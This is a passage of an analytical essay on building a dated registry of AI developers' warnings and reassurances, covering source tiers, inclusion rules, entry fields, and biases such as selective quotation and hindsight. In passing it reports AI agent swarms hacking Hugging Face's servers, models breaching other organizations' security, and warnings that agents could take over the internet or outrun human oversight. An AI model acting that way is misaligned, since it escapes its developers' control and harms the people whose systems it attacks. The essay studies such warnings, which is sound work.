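# Compiling a dated registry of AI developers' danger claims, and the selection biases involved

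## What is a registry of danger claims, and why keep one?

A registry of danger claims is a dated list of the warnings that AI companies issue about their own technology. Its compilers follow a published rule for what to include and preserve the source of each warning so that readers can later check how it turned out.

A *developer* is a company that trains advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A *danger claim* is a developer's statement that an AI system can cause, or will be able to cause, serious harm. A *reassurance* is a developer's statement that a given danger is absent, low or under control. One announcement can contain both, and a compiler would have to treat them separately. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic said it had strengthened its latest models' safeguards against research that could lead to biological weapons, but added that "as models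 become increasingly capable, their risks will increase" unless developers and others act (ABC News, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026).

An *entry* is one claim in the registry, with its exact words, speaker, date, deadline and test. A good example comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI had disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a more capable swarm, equally out of line with its makers' intentions, could have caused catastrophic damage, and he gave a time by which he feared one might exist. As an entry, the claim might look like this:

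| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Exact words | "such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet" |
| Speaker | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic |
| Date | September 12, 2026 |
| Deadline | September 12, 2027, the far end of his "6–12 months" |
| Test | Whether AI agents have, by then, the ability to seize the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers |

Amodei dated the essay only by month, so the day comes from *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), a report on the news site Axios. The report also shows why an entry needs the exact words. According to its summary line, Amodei warned that swarms "could take over the internet as soon as six months from now", which leaves out the later half of his range. Anyone working from the summary might dismiss the warning as wrong in March 2027, six months too early. Amodei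 was also describing an ability, so if nobody has taken over the internet by the deadline, that will not by itself prove him wrong.

### The dispute of September 2026

Amodei's essay was one of several warnings that came while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. The overlap had begun in June. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, noted that within two weeks the two companies had published papers on the dangers of rapid AI development, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially for stock-market listings.

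The warnings grew sharper in September. On the 8th, OpenAI's chief scientist called for a slowdown, while the company announced that its AI agents now did three days' work for every day's work its human researchers did (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). Amodei's essay followed four days later. On the 23rd, he and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, addressed the United Nations Security Council. Amodei said that AI, "if managed poorly", could be a risk to humanity as a whole, and Altman said "We could lose control of the future to AI" (ABC News, 2026, *Tech leaders to UN*). Altman also told the Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable and that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

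Governments disagreed about how much weight to give all this. ABC News reported that the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council it could not ignore the two men "because they are right". The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, answered that worries about control were no reason to pause development or build new global institutions. President Trump had dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX".

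On September 27 the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain. The story, which ran as ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), suggested that the companies had political goals ahead of the American midterm elections and that they and their investors stood to make money from the listings. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the agency that the companies seemed to be courting public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

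The critics agree that the warnings serve the companies, but they differ on how. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, says the large companies present themselves as the safest bet for investors and suppliers and so shut out smaller rivals, "using the safety as the reason". Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), a shorter version of the same story, quotes him. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that exist today, such as the military use of AI. The media scholar Michael Serazio sees the warnings as advertising. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he argued that companies with enormous valuations need to be selling enormously powerful products, and that no product sounds more powerful than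 one that could end civilization.

The companies replied that their record predates the listings. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Amodei had anticipated the charge in his essay, writing that Anthropic had kept informing the public about risks and arguing for regulation even when this got it "accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture" (an industry bending its regulators to its own interests).

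Later events made the question of motive more pressing but did not settle it. On October 26, Anthropic (2026) filed its public registration statement, which describes the company's business to prospective shareholders. Two weeks later, Anthropic (2026) began presenting investors with an offer of 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58 billion to $64 billion in all. With that much money at stake, suspicion is reasonable. But after reading the filing closely, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it mentions existential risk only briefly and that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

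This counts against the simplest version of the advertising theory, since one would expect the pitch to be aimed at investors, and they got the calmer version. The point is not decisive, because investors also read newspapers. The filing is also awkward for Anthropic. Amodei had written in September that companies must pursue recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds the next generation of AI, "very carefully, if at all", but by Mowshowitz's reading, the filing puts it at the core of the business plan.

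### Why a few quotations cannot settle it

Both camps argue largely from remembered examples, and there are enough to support either. A critic who wants to show Altman as an alarmist can quote the Security Council speech. He was more reassuring in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wrote that "in the most important ways, the 2030s may not be wildly different". But in the next paragraph he wrote that in other very important ways they probably would be, so both sides can quote the same page.

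Amodei is as easy to quote selectively. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) told readers to "avoid doomerism" and complained that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk had risen to the top in 2023 and 2024. He was trying to map the risks of powerful AI in that essay, and his complaint was about the manner of earlier warnings. Eight months later he was calling for a slowdown. Quoted without that context, the two statements look like a reversal, perhaps one that the share sale explains.

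Older warnings are no easier to use. Serazio begins with the March 2023 open letter, signed by Elon Musk and others, that called for a halt to the development of more powerful AI systems. He describes it so that readers first take it for something from 2026, implying that such panics recur regularly. Amodei, by contrast, says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models could not yet act coherently in the world, but that they now can. One letter is not enough to tell whether the people warning in 2023 were wrong or early.

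Both sides are making claims about a pattern across many statements. If the critics are right, warnings should become more frequent or more severe as the listings approach. If the companies are right, similar warnings should go back years; Amodei's essay, for example, links to Senate testimony he gave in July 2023. Comparing the periods requires collecting statements from all of them by the same rule. Even then, a rise in warnings during 2026 could come from an honest developer or a calculating one, because the models also became much more capable that year.

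### Four possible outcomes

Whether developers' warnings have been right is a separate question from why they gave them. Any particular danger falls into one of four cases, depending on whether a developer warned of it and whether the harm happened.

| | The harm happened | The harm did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer warned** | Warned and it happened: the warning came true | Warned and it did not: the warning was mistaken, or someone acted on it in time |
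| **The developer did not warn** | Not warned and it happened: the harm came without notice from the developer | Not warned and it did not: the silence was justified, and hardly anyone remarks on it |

A list of warnings, even a complete one, fills only the top row. A reader can use it to work out what share of the warnings came true, but not what share of the harms came with a warning. If a developer issued one warning that came true and gave none before nine other disasters, its top row would still be perfect. Shoker's complaint is about the bottom row. She thinks developers talk too little about harms already under way, and counting the warnings they did give can't test that.

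To fill the bottom left cell (harms that nobody warned of), compilers have to start from the harms and work backwards. ABC News reported that in July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken through other organizations' digital security. For each case, a compiler would need to search that company's earlier statements. The bottom right cell is harder to fill because the dangers that nobody mentioned and that never came are endless. Compilers can make them countable by fixing a list of dangers in advance and checking each one. Reassurances help because a developer that called a danger low has left a dated statement to check.

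Some claims can't be placed in a cell yet. Amodei's deadline runs to September 2027, so his entry stays open until then. He published the warning to bring about a slowdown that might prevent the harm, so his case also shows why the top right cell mixes warnings that were wrong with warnings that helped prevent the harm.

### How a record can mislead

Compilers measure hits or misses against the *denominator*, the number of all claims that could have been counted. Three failures in four warnings would be a much worse record than three in four hundred. Serazio's comparison of 2023 with 2026 has no denominator because it leaves out anything developers said in between.

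*Selection bias* occurs when the claims in a collection differ systematically from the claims that developers made. For example, a speech about losing control of the future gets far more news coverage than a mild paragraph in a share prospectus, so a registry compiled from headlines will make developers sound more alarmed than they were.

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an outcome as having been foreseeable once it is known. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that a small misalignment multiplied across hundreds of millions of users could do a great deal of harm. He was writing about the number of people who rely on ChatGPT, but after the Hugging Face break-in a compiler might be tempted to record the remark as a prediction of rogue agents.

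The main protection is to record claims early. Compilers record a *prospective entry* before they know the outcome and a *retrospective entry* afterwards. Amodei's claim can still be a prospective entry, but anything a developer said in June 2026 about agents breaking out of their tests can now only be a retrospective one. Retrospective entries are still worth having, but they need a label because whoever selects and words them already knows the outcome.

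### What the record leaves out

Even a complete registry, with every entry prospective, would not reveal whether a speaker was sincere. It records what was said and what happened, and whether a warning comes true doesn't show whether the speaker believed it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, insisted that the people building AI believe in the danger and that their warnings were not a marketing stunt. Serazio replied that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising. Private documents would be better evidence of sincerity, as would acts that hurt the company's business. OpenAI's pause in training is a candidate, depending on how long it lasted and how much it hurt the business.

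The outcome also doesn't show whether a warning was reasonable when the speaker gave it. Someone who sees a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe has good reason to speak up, even though the catastrophe probably won't happen. To judge Amodei's warning fairly, we would need to know what he knew in September 2026 about his own company's models and the Hugging Face incident, and how likely he thought the danger was. He called it "my worry" and gave no probability, so even many entries like his would not show whether he was right as often as he expected to be.

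## Which statements should count?

Before collecting anything, compilers need to choose a *source pool* (the documents, interviews and accounts they will search) and an *inclusion rule* (the written criteria for which statements enter the registry). A registry of statements from Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 would make the company look calm if the pool were share-offering filings, but frightened if it were employees' social media posts.

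The kinds of source differ most in how firmly they bind the company. The table begins with the most binding.

| Kind of source | Who usually approves the words | How precise they tend to be |
|---|---|---|
| Legally required documents | Lawyers and senior officers | Careful about facts, vague about dates and odds |
| Safety frameworks | The company's leadership, with advice from a safety team | Exact about what would be dangerous, vague about when |
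| System cards and risk reports | Research teams, then leadership | Exact about tests on particular models |
| Testimony and government submissions | Policy staff and lawyers, though a witness answers questions alone | Some dates, few probabilities |
| Executives' essays | The executive | Some dates, many hedges |
| Live interviews | Nobody | Loose, but sometimes the only source of a number |
| Posts by current and former staff | Nobody but the writer | Anything from a percentage to a slogan |

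### What the law makes companies publish

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers companies that train "frontier" models, the most powerful ones. The largest of these companies must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model they release, a report summarizing their assessment of catastrophic risk. The law counts a single incident as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A large developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about such risks can be fined up to $1 million, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

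The main advantage of these reports for a registry is that companies must file them at every release. A company therefore cannot stay silent when a warning would be awkward, and compilers can check the reports against the releases for gaps. But the duty began only in January 2026, so these reports cannot show whether developers gave similar warnings before they planned to sell shares. Companies may also redact trade secrets and security details, and their assessments of the risks from using models internally go to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public.

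The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, yields less public material. Companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses what the EU calls systemic risk. They need to publish only a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk. Compilers should include published summaries, but they can't treat a missing one as a sign that the company was hiding something.

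The chief executive, the finance chief and most of the directors sign a share-offering filing, and buyers who lose money can sue over a material misstatement or omission in it. American law shields many corporate forecasts from such suits, but not those in an initial public offering. The company's lawyers therefore have good reason to list dangers but little reason to say when they might occur.

In September 2026, while Anthropic's filing was still pending, Sean O'Kane of the news site TechCrunch joked about the company's lawyers working out how to tell investors that its technology might destroy humanity and that this would be bad for business, according to 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese report on the discussion. Zvi Mowshowitz found that the filing, which followed in October, contained only a little about existential risk. Excluding filings from the registry would lose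 the one document in which directors answer to investors for what they omit, but relying on filings alone would leave out every developer that has never sold shares to the public.

### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A safety framework is a company's policy for deciding when a model needs stronger protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out who is responsible for such a policy. An internal Safety Advisory Group approves each threat description and recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

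Frameworks contain the most exact definitions of danger that developers publish, but their thresholds aren't danger claims. OpenAI, for example, set one threshold at a model that meaningfully helps a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. It was describing what it would do if a model reached that point, without taking a view on whether one will.

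Compilers should look for sentences that commit the company to a claim. OpenAI included two in the introduction to its framework. It wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, "aren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks" in areas like biology and cybersecurity. It also wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems that "will soon have the capability to create meaningful risk of severe harm". The first statement is a reassurance about the models of April 2025, and the second is a danger claim with no deadline more specific than "soon". A registry that excluded frameworks would miss both statements, along with the company's own account of what it means by danger.

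OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is a much higher bar than California's. A registry needs one bar for every company, and California's legal one is the better choice because no developer wrote it for itself. Even that bar would exclude warnings of events like the Hugging Face break-in, which killed nobody and, as far as anyone has reported, did far less than $1 billion in damage. A registry should include such warnings, so the sample rule at the end of this section also counts warnings of AI acting outside its developer's control.

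A *system card* is the report that a developer publishes with a new model. A *risk report* assesses the dangers of a company's models more broadly. Both are precise because researchers write them from test results, and a registry that left them out would lose most of the reassurances that anyone can check. They also lean towards reassurance, because a model that a company found too dangerous to release would not get a system card. Some of the reasoning also stays private. For example, the August 2026 risk report that Amodei linked to in his September essay is redacted.

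SB 53 has made these documents harder to distinguish from legally required ones. OpenAI published its April 2025 framework voluntarily, but one it publishes in 2026 fulfills a legal duty. Compilers can label each document with its legal status on the day it appeared.

### One forecast in four wordings

Companies write to governments because they want something, so their submissions tend to be bolder than their filings. In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy its recommendations for a national AI plan, including a forecast of when "powerful AI" would arrive. Anthropic uses the term for a system that matches or beats Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can carry out long tasks on its own. Amodei adds in his description that millions of copies could run at once.

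Ryan Greenblatt's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (Redwood Research, late 2025) quotes and compares four versions of Anthropic's forecast. People often cite the forecast as a plain expectation of powerful AI by early 2027. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can.

| Where it appeared | Words | Strength |
|---|---|---|
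| Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) | "I think it could come as early as 2026", though it might take much longer | A possibility |
| Anthropic's blog post about the submission | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | An expectation |
| The submission itself | "powerful AI systems could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | A possibility, with a longer window |
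| The submission, in another passage | "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration" | A flat prediction, with a deadline of January 2029 |

The famous version comes from the blog post, where Anthropic attributed it to an essay in which Amodei had written something weaker. Even Greenblatt's main text presents the sentence as part of the recommendations to the government, and only a footnote explains which words came from which document. Anyone who copied the quotation from the main text would attribute it to the wrong document.

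Greenblatt then estimated how confident Anthropic was. "We expect" suggested to him a probability above 50%, while "could" and "pretty well on track" suggested a substantial chance, perhaps above 25%. He read the line about the current Administration as about an 80% chance by January 2029. That would probably imply a fairly high chance by mid-2027, though he thought it could also fit with only 25% by then. He settled on about 50% for early 2027.

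The choice of probability affects how much a miss should count against Anthropic. Forecasts at 50% should fail half the time, and forecasts at 25% should fail three times in four, so a single failure would be weak evidence against the company on either reading. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had meant 80%. Compilers should therefore leave the probability blank in the entry and record Greenblatt's 50% as one analyst's reading, so that they don't score Anthropic on a number it never gave.

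Greenblatt also proposed a test for the forecast. He would call it clearly wrong if, at the start of July 2027, AI systems obviously could do none of three things: automate AI research, automate the remote scientific work of a typical company in most fields, or do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%. He made that estimate before the acceleration that Amodei dates to roughly the summer of 2026, and the forecast remains open.

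A registry should list the blog post and the submission separately because their wording and deadlines differ. Both are official company statements, but they don't necessarily reflect the views of everyone who works there. Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic, apart from Amodei and the co-founder Jack Clark, who expected powerful AI so soon.

The case also shows why compilers can't easily leave out executives' essays. Anthropic cited one of Amodei's as the source of a company forecast, although he publishes them on a personal website and a strict reader might call them private opinion. Without the essay, nobody could see that the company had stated the forecast more firmly than its chief executive had.

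Including interviews is harder to defend, because nobody checks the words beforehand and speakers are less precise. Amodei's forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code came from a spoken answer in 2025. Later that year, according to Redwood Research, results in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed to a speed-up of only 20–40% for Anthropic's own employees. The two figures measure different things, and people remember the one from the interview. Leaving interviews out would exclude many imprecise claims, but also some of the few forecasts with numbers and dates, which are the easiest to check.

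### The staff posts of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8 prompted a series of posts by people still working at AI companies. The most quoted was by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the research on making AI systems do what their makers intend. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

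The figure changed as it spread. *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, 2026) kept the words "more than". *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) dropped them, which turned a minimum into an estimate. *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) attributed the figure to the wrong man and moved the deadline six years earlier.

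An entry should give the time zone with the date, because sources can date the same post differently. Stanciuc dates Hubinger's post to the day after Coxon's, and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* dates Coxon's to Wednesday, while most outlets say Tuesday. The number in each X post's address encodes the time of posting. According to those numbers, Coxon posted at 5:04 p.m. on Tuesday in California, when it was already Wednesday in London, and Hubinger posted 83 minutes later.

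Some critics think a number like Hubinger's should never have appeared. Gold (2026) argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that when an alignment science lead says "10%", journalists and the public take it for an expert estimate. Yet nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. According to 凤凰网, Anthony Ha of TechCrunch similarly argued that the figure is a subjective probability with no checkable calculation behind it.

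This is a good reason to label the entry as a personal estimate, but the entry still belongs in the registry, because listing a claim records that someone made it and doesn't imply that it is true. If compilers admitted only well-founded warnings, they would be judging the claims before the outcome was known.

Hubinger's remarks also need splitting. The sentence with "we" is about what his colleagues believe, while the percentage is his own estimate. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which is a statement about the company's preparations. According to Maxwell, Hubinger also described current risks as low, which is a reassurance. A compiler who recorded only the 10% figure would make him sound more alarmed about the present than he was.

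Coxon's thread of seven posts is harder to classify. In the first, he criticized the companies' conduct, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as quoted in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) and elsewhere. In a later post he made a danger claim, that AI systems will "soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything" and gain real power and resources. The line that drew the most attention was that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. It is quoted in *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red on AI’s potential* (2026), on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, which reproduced part of the thread.

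Coxon's sentence is a claim about what the people building AI believe, so a survey of AI developers' staff could test it. It could be true even if the world reaches 2030 unharmed. Compilers should therefore record it as a claim about belief and leave it out of any count of failed extinction predictions.

His standing is uncertain too. Fortune's headline says he worked three years "at the lab", but his post says those years covered both OpenAI and Anthropic. Paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a blogger's account of the affair, credits him with four months at Anthropic but says in the same passage that he joined in July, which would make it about ten weeks at most. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, not on safety. An entry should give his job and employment dates and let readers decide how much they matter.

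A more basic difficulty is that this registry defines a danger claim as coming from a developer, and Coxon had just stopped working for one. paddo reports that two colleagues, both Anthropic researchers, called his account "broadly accurate", and on September 13 Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." An endorsement should count only for what the endorser says in his or her own words, so Amodei's remark should not be treated as Anthropic adopting the thread. He didn't name the parts he agreed with, and he plainly rejected some. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, whereas Amodei had written on September 12 that pacing did not mean halting training.

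### Narrow or broad?

A narrow registry would admit only official documents. Its advocates can point out that someone with authority approved every word, so a company can't disown a claim that turns out badly. They can also offer a complete list of sources to use as a denominator. Two people who search the same filings, frameworks and system cards ought to find the same claims, while nobody can list everything that thousands of employees have posted or said on podcasts. A narrow registry is also fairer to companies in one respect, since it doesn't hold them to their researchers' personal opinions.

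A registry of only official statements would have missed the September post in which the head of alignment science put the risk of extinction above 10%. It would have recorded Anthropic's statement to CBS about Coxon's resignation, which, according to paddo, referred to "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Coxon alleged that executives deliberately "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while admitting fear in private. If he is right, the more official a statement is, the more it understates the danger the company believes exists.

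A broad registry would include such posts, but its compilers would find the famous ones first. Paddo counted 169 million views for Coxon's opening post by September 13. Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI, over similar concerns, had reached about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million. Compilers who record whatever they come across would be sure to find Coxon's post, might well miss Sharma's, and would almost certainly miss a post with 400 views by an employee who thought the danger was exaggerated. Not all posts are spontaneous, either. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread went up.

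The sensible compromise is to admit all these sources but label each entry by tier and report the tiers separately. Four labels are enough. "Required" covers legally required documents, and "official" covers whatever else the company publishes or submits in its own name. "Executive" covers essays, interviews and posts by people whose job titles are on a published list, and "staff" covers those by everyone else, with former employees marked as such. The list has to be written before any entries are labelled, because without it each compiler would classify people by instinct. Stanciuc, for example, called Hubinger a "serving executive", though Hubinger leads one research area.

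For the staff tier, compilers also need to decide in advance which accounts to search, choosing them by role. They might follow the heads of every safety and research team at each developer, whether or not those people ever say anything alarming. That would leave out most employees, but readers could see who was left out.

Separate reporting lets readers compare the tiers. If staff regularly gave graver warnings than their employers published in the same months, that would support Coxon's allegation, though people who choose to post may be more worried than colleagues who don't. Someone may still combine the tiers and announce that "developers" were wrong a certain percentage of the time. Compilers can't prevent this, but they can decline to publish a combined figure themselves.

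### Border cases

Some forecasts describe what AI will be able to do without mentioning danger. Anthropic's expectation of powerful AI is one example. In another, from 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described an internal goal of automated AI research by March 2028 and added that the company might be "quite wrong" about the dates, as quoted by Redwood Research. Including every capability forecast would fill the registry with product announcements.

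A statement that only implies danger can reasonably count if the developer had already called the capability dangerous in writing. Pachocki's goal qualifies because OpenAI had listed fully automated AI research as a critical threshold in its framework, on the grounds that it could outrun the company's oversight and put human control at risk. Anthropic's forecast also qualifies, because the company's Responsible Scaling Policy already treated the automation of AI research as a reason for stronger safeguards. Both entries need a label saying that the danger is implied, and Pachocki's needs a second label saying that he was stating a goal as much as a prediction.

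Developers also say that they cannot rule a danger out. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model gave meaningful help towards weapons of mass destruction, though it did not claim that the model did. Such statements belong in the registry because they often mark when a company stops offering reassurance, but they should never count as failed warnings merely because no attack followed. Later evidence that the company could have ruled the danger out at the time can prove them wrong.

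A jointly signed statement should count as one entry, however many people sign it. In 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support international efforts to pace automated AI development. DW11 (2026) noted in *DW11's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and several Anthropic co-founders, but no chief executives. Counting each signature would let a single letter outweigh everything else in the registry. Compilers should list the signatories under the entry and attribute the statement to a company only if the company or its chief executive signed. OpenAI's account shared the letter on X, but that doesn't meet this standard. Because the letter requests a policy, it would belong in the registry only if its text also asserts a danger.

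Repeated warnings can inflate the count in the same way. An executive who gives the same warning in ten interviews has made one claim, which should count as one failure if it proves wrong. The original entry should list the dates of the later interviews, because researchers will need them to study whether warnings became more frequent before a company's share sales. A repeated warning should get a new entry only if the speaker changes the deadline, the probability or the harm.

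Press paraphrases should be used only to find original statements, not as entries. The Associated Press summary of Amodei's warning about swarms, carried by ABC News, was better than most and kept both ends of his range. But it added the condition that the danger would arise "unless companies devoted more time" to safeguards, which is absent from the words quoted in Amodei's entry. A compiler who relied on the paraphrase might cancel the prediction as soon as companies added safeguards. If the original statement is no longer available, the registry can use a direct quotation from a named outlet, labeled as a substitute.

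When a speaker states a condition, the entry should include it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objected to the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argued that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Someone who thinks this way will usually attach an "if" or an "unless" to a warning, and omitting it would change the claim.

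The registry should include reassurances on the same terms as warnings, because without them a company that warned of everything would look the same as one that warned selectively. OpenAI's sentence about the limits of its 2025 models qualifies because it names the dangers and the systems. A general claim of strong safeguards, like Anthropic's to CBS, names neither and should be left out unless the full statement is more specific.

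### A sample inclusion rule

Compilers can borrow methods from AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group. AGORA admits documents that "directly and substantively" address AI, and Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* acknowledges that applying this standard takes judgment. To limit disagreement, the group uses written screening instructions and a searchable archive of past questions. A second person reviews each annotated document, and unresolved disputes go to the project's leaders. The group also splits huge documents, such as annual defense bills, into separate records for the parts that concern AI, which is also the right way to treat a system card or a share filing.

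The group also distinguishes what AGORA is meant to cover from what it covers so far, and warns that the collection leans towards recent American material. A registry of danger claims should publish the same kind of notice, since its staff tier in particular will always have gaps. The rule itself can be short if the lists of sources and job titles sit beside it:

A public statement from January 2023 onward should count if a developer, or a current or former employee, says in their own words that an AI system can or will be able to cause serious harm, that they cannot rule this out, or that the risk is low. Serious harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, more than $1 billion in damage, or AI acting outside its developer's control. A capability forecast should count only if the developer has already called that capability dangerous in writing. The search should cover only the listed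 sources. A repeated claim should get a new entry only if its deadline, probability or harm changes. The registry should label every entry required, official, executive or staff, and report each label separately.

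## How does a statement become an entry that can be checked?

Once a statement passes the inclusion rule, compilers must record it so that two strangers could check it the same way. Amodei's September 2026 warning about swarms needed only five fields because he named a specific ability and gave a time. Many warnings are less specific, and one he gave three years earlier shows what else an entry needs.

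On July 25, 2023, Amodei testified under oath to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to find out whether AI could help people misuse biology. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that isn't on Google or in a textbook. He said AI tools could already supply part of this knowledge, "albeit incompletely and unreliably", and warned that they might supply the rest within two to three years. The table turns that warning into an entry, using the official transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

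| Field | Why an entry needs it | The 2023 warning |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words, with context | Paraphrases change claims | "AI systems will be able to fill in all the missing pieces", which he called a "substantial risk"; stored with the whole passage |
| Speaker and role | Readers need to know who can answer for the claim | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic |
| Date | The deadline runs from it | July 25, 2023 |
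| Kind of harm | Readers can then compare similar warnings | Large-scale biological attacks |
| Capability or actual harm | An ability can exist without anyone using it | Capability |
| Deadline | A claim without one can never fail | July 25, 2026, the far end of "2 to 3 years" |
| Stated probability | A 10% warning should fail far more often than a 90% one | None |
| Conditions | A claim may lapse if its condition isn't met | None in the spoken statement, one in the written version |
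| Resolution source | Somebody has to settle disputes | None named |

The deadline has passed, so anyone who adds this entry now must label it retrospective. The outcome is blank here because several fields need work before anyone could judge the warning fairly.

### Where the testimony is conditional

In a longer text filed with the committee, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, Amodei (2023) also warned that AI would be able to fill in the missing pieces "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He left out that condition when he spoke. He also stated the consequence more strongly in speech. He wrote that the change "could greatly widen" the range of people with the technical capability for an attack, but when speaking he described it as "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks".

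Amodei repeated the condition at the end of the hearing, when Senator Josh Hawley asked each witness for recommendations. He said that unless something restrained what people could do with AI systems, "we're going to have a really bad time". His earlier spoken statement summarized the document he had just filed, and nothing suggests that he had changed his mind in between. The fairest entry therefore uses the spoken words as its text and records the written condition beside them.

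The condition is harder to interpret. On one reading, Amodei was describing what a model could do with its safeguards removed, so testers could check the claim on an unprotected model however careful developers had been. On another, he was predicting what would happen if companies and governments did nothing, so if they acted, nobody could judge the claim right or wrong. It is also unclear whose guardrails count. Amodei warned that even if responsible developers succeeded, bad actors could build their own AI, steal a model or adapt an open-source one, so a single company's precautions might not meet the condition.

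Compilers have to choose between these readings, or list both, before they look at the outcome. Otherwise the warning's defenders can say the guardrails worked, its critics can say nothing happened, and neither side can be proved wrong.

### Three wordings in one afternoon

Under questioning, Amodei restated the warning more firmly, telling Senator Richard Blumenthal that the biological risks in his testimony were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". "Likely" normally means more than 50%, while a "substantial risk" can be well below that, especially when the harm is terrible. Later he told Hawley, "I would really target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024."

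The last version, "2026", moves the deadline from July 2026, three years after the hearing, to December 31. It is also unclear whether he was forecasting when the danger would arrive or giving the date by which he wanted protections in place, since he had just said that Congress needed to act fast. The entry should keep July 2026 as its deadline, because that comes from the prepared statement, and list the other wordings as variants.

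Other people restated the claim less accurately. Blumenthal, who had read the written testimony, said in his opening remarks that a number of the witnesses had put the timeline at two years. IBJ's press report *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* said Amodei feared that AI could be used to create bioweapons "in as little as two years". Both gave the near end of his range and omitted the far end, as Axios did with his swarm warning in 2026.

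Even a transcript can contain errors. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, published an unofficial version on Tech Policy Press four days after the hearing. It gives "philanthropic" for Anthropic, the company Amodei co-founded, and "human extension" for Blumenthal's worry about human extinction, and it advises readers to check quotations against the video. Amodei's main sentence is transcribed correctly. The official record is dated 2024, so a compiler working in the summer of 2023 would have had to use the unofficial transcript, label it as unofficial and replace it later.

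### Who could settle it?

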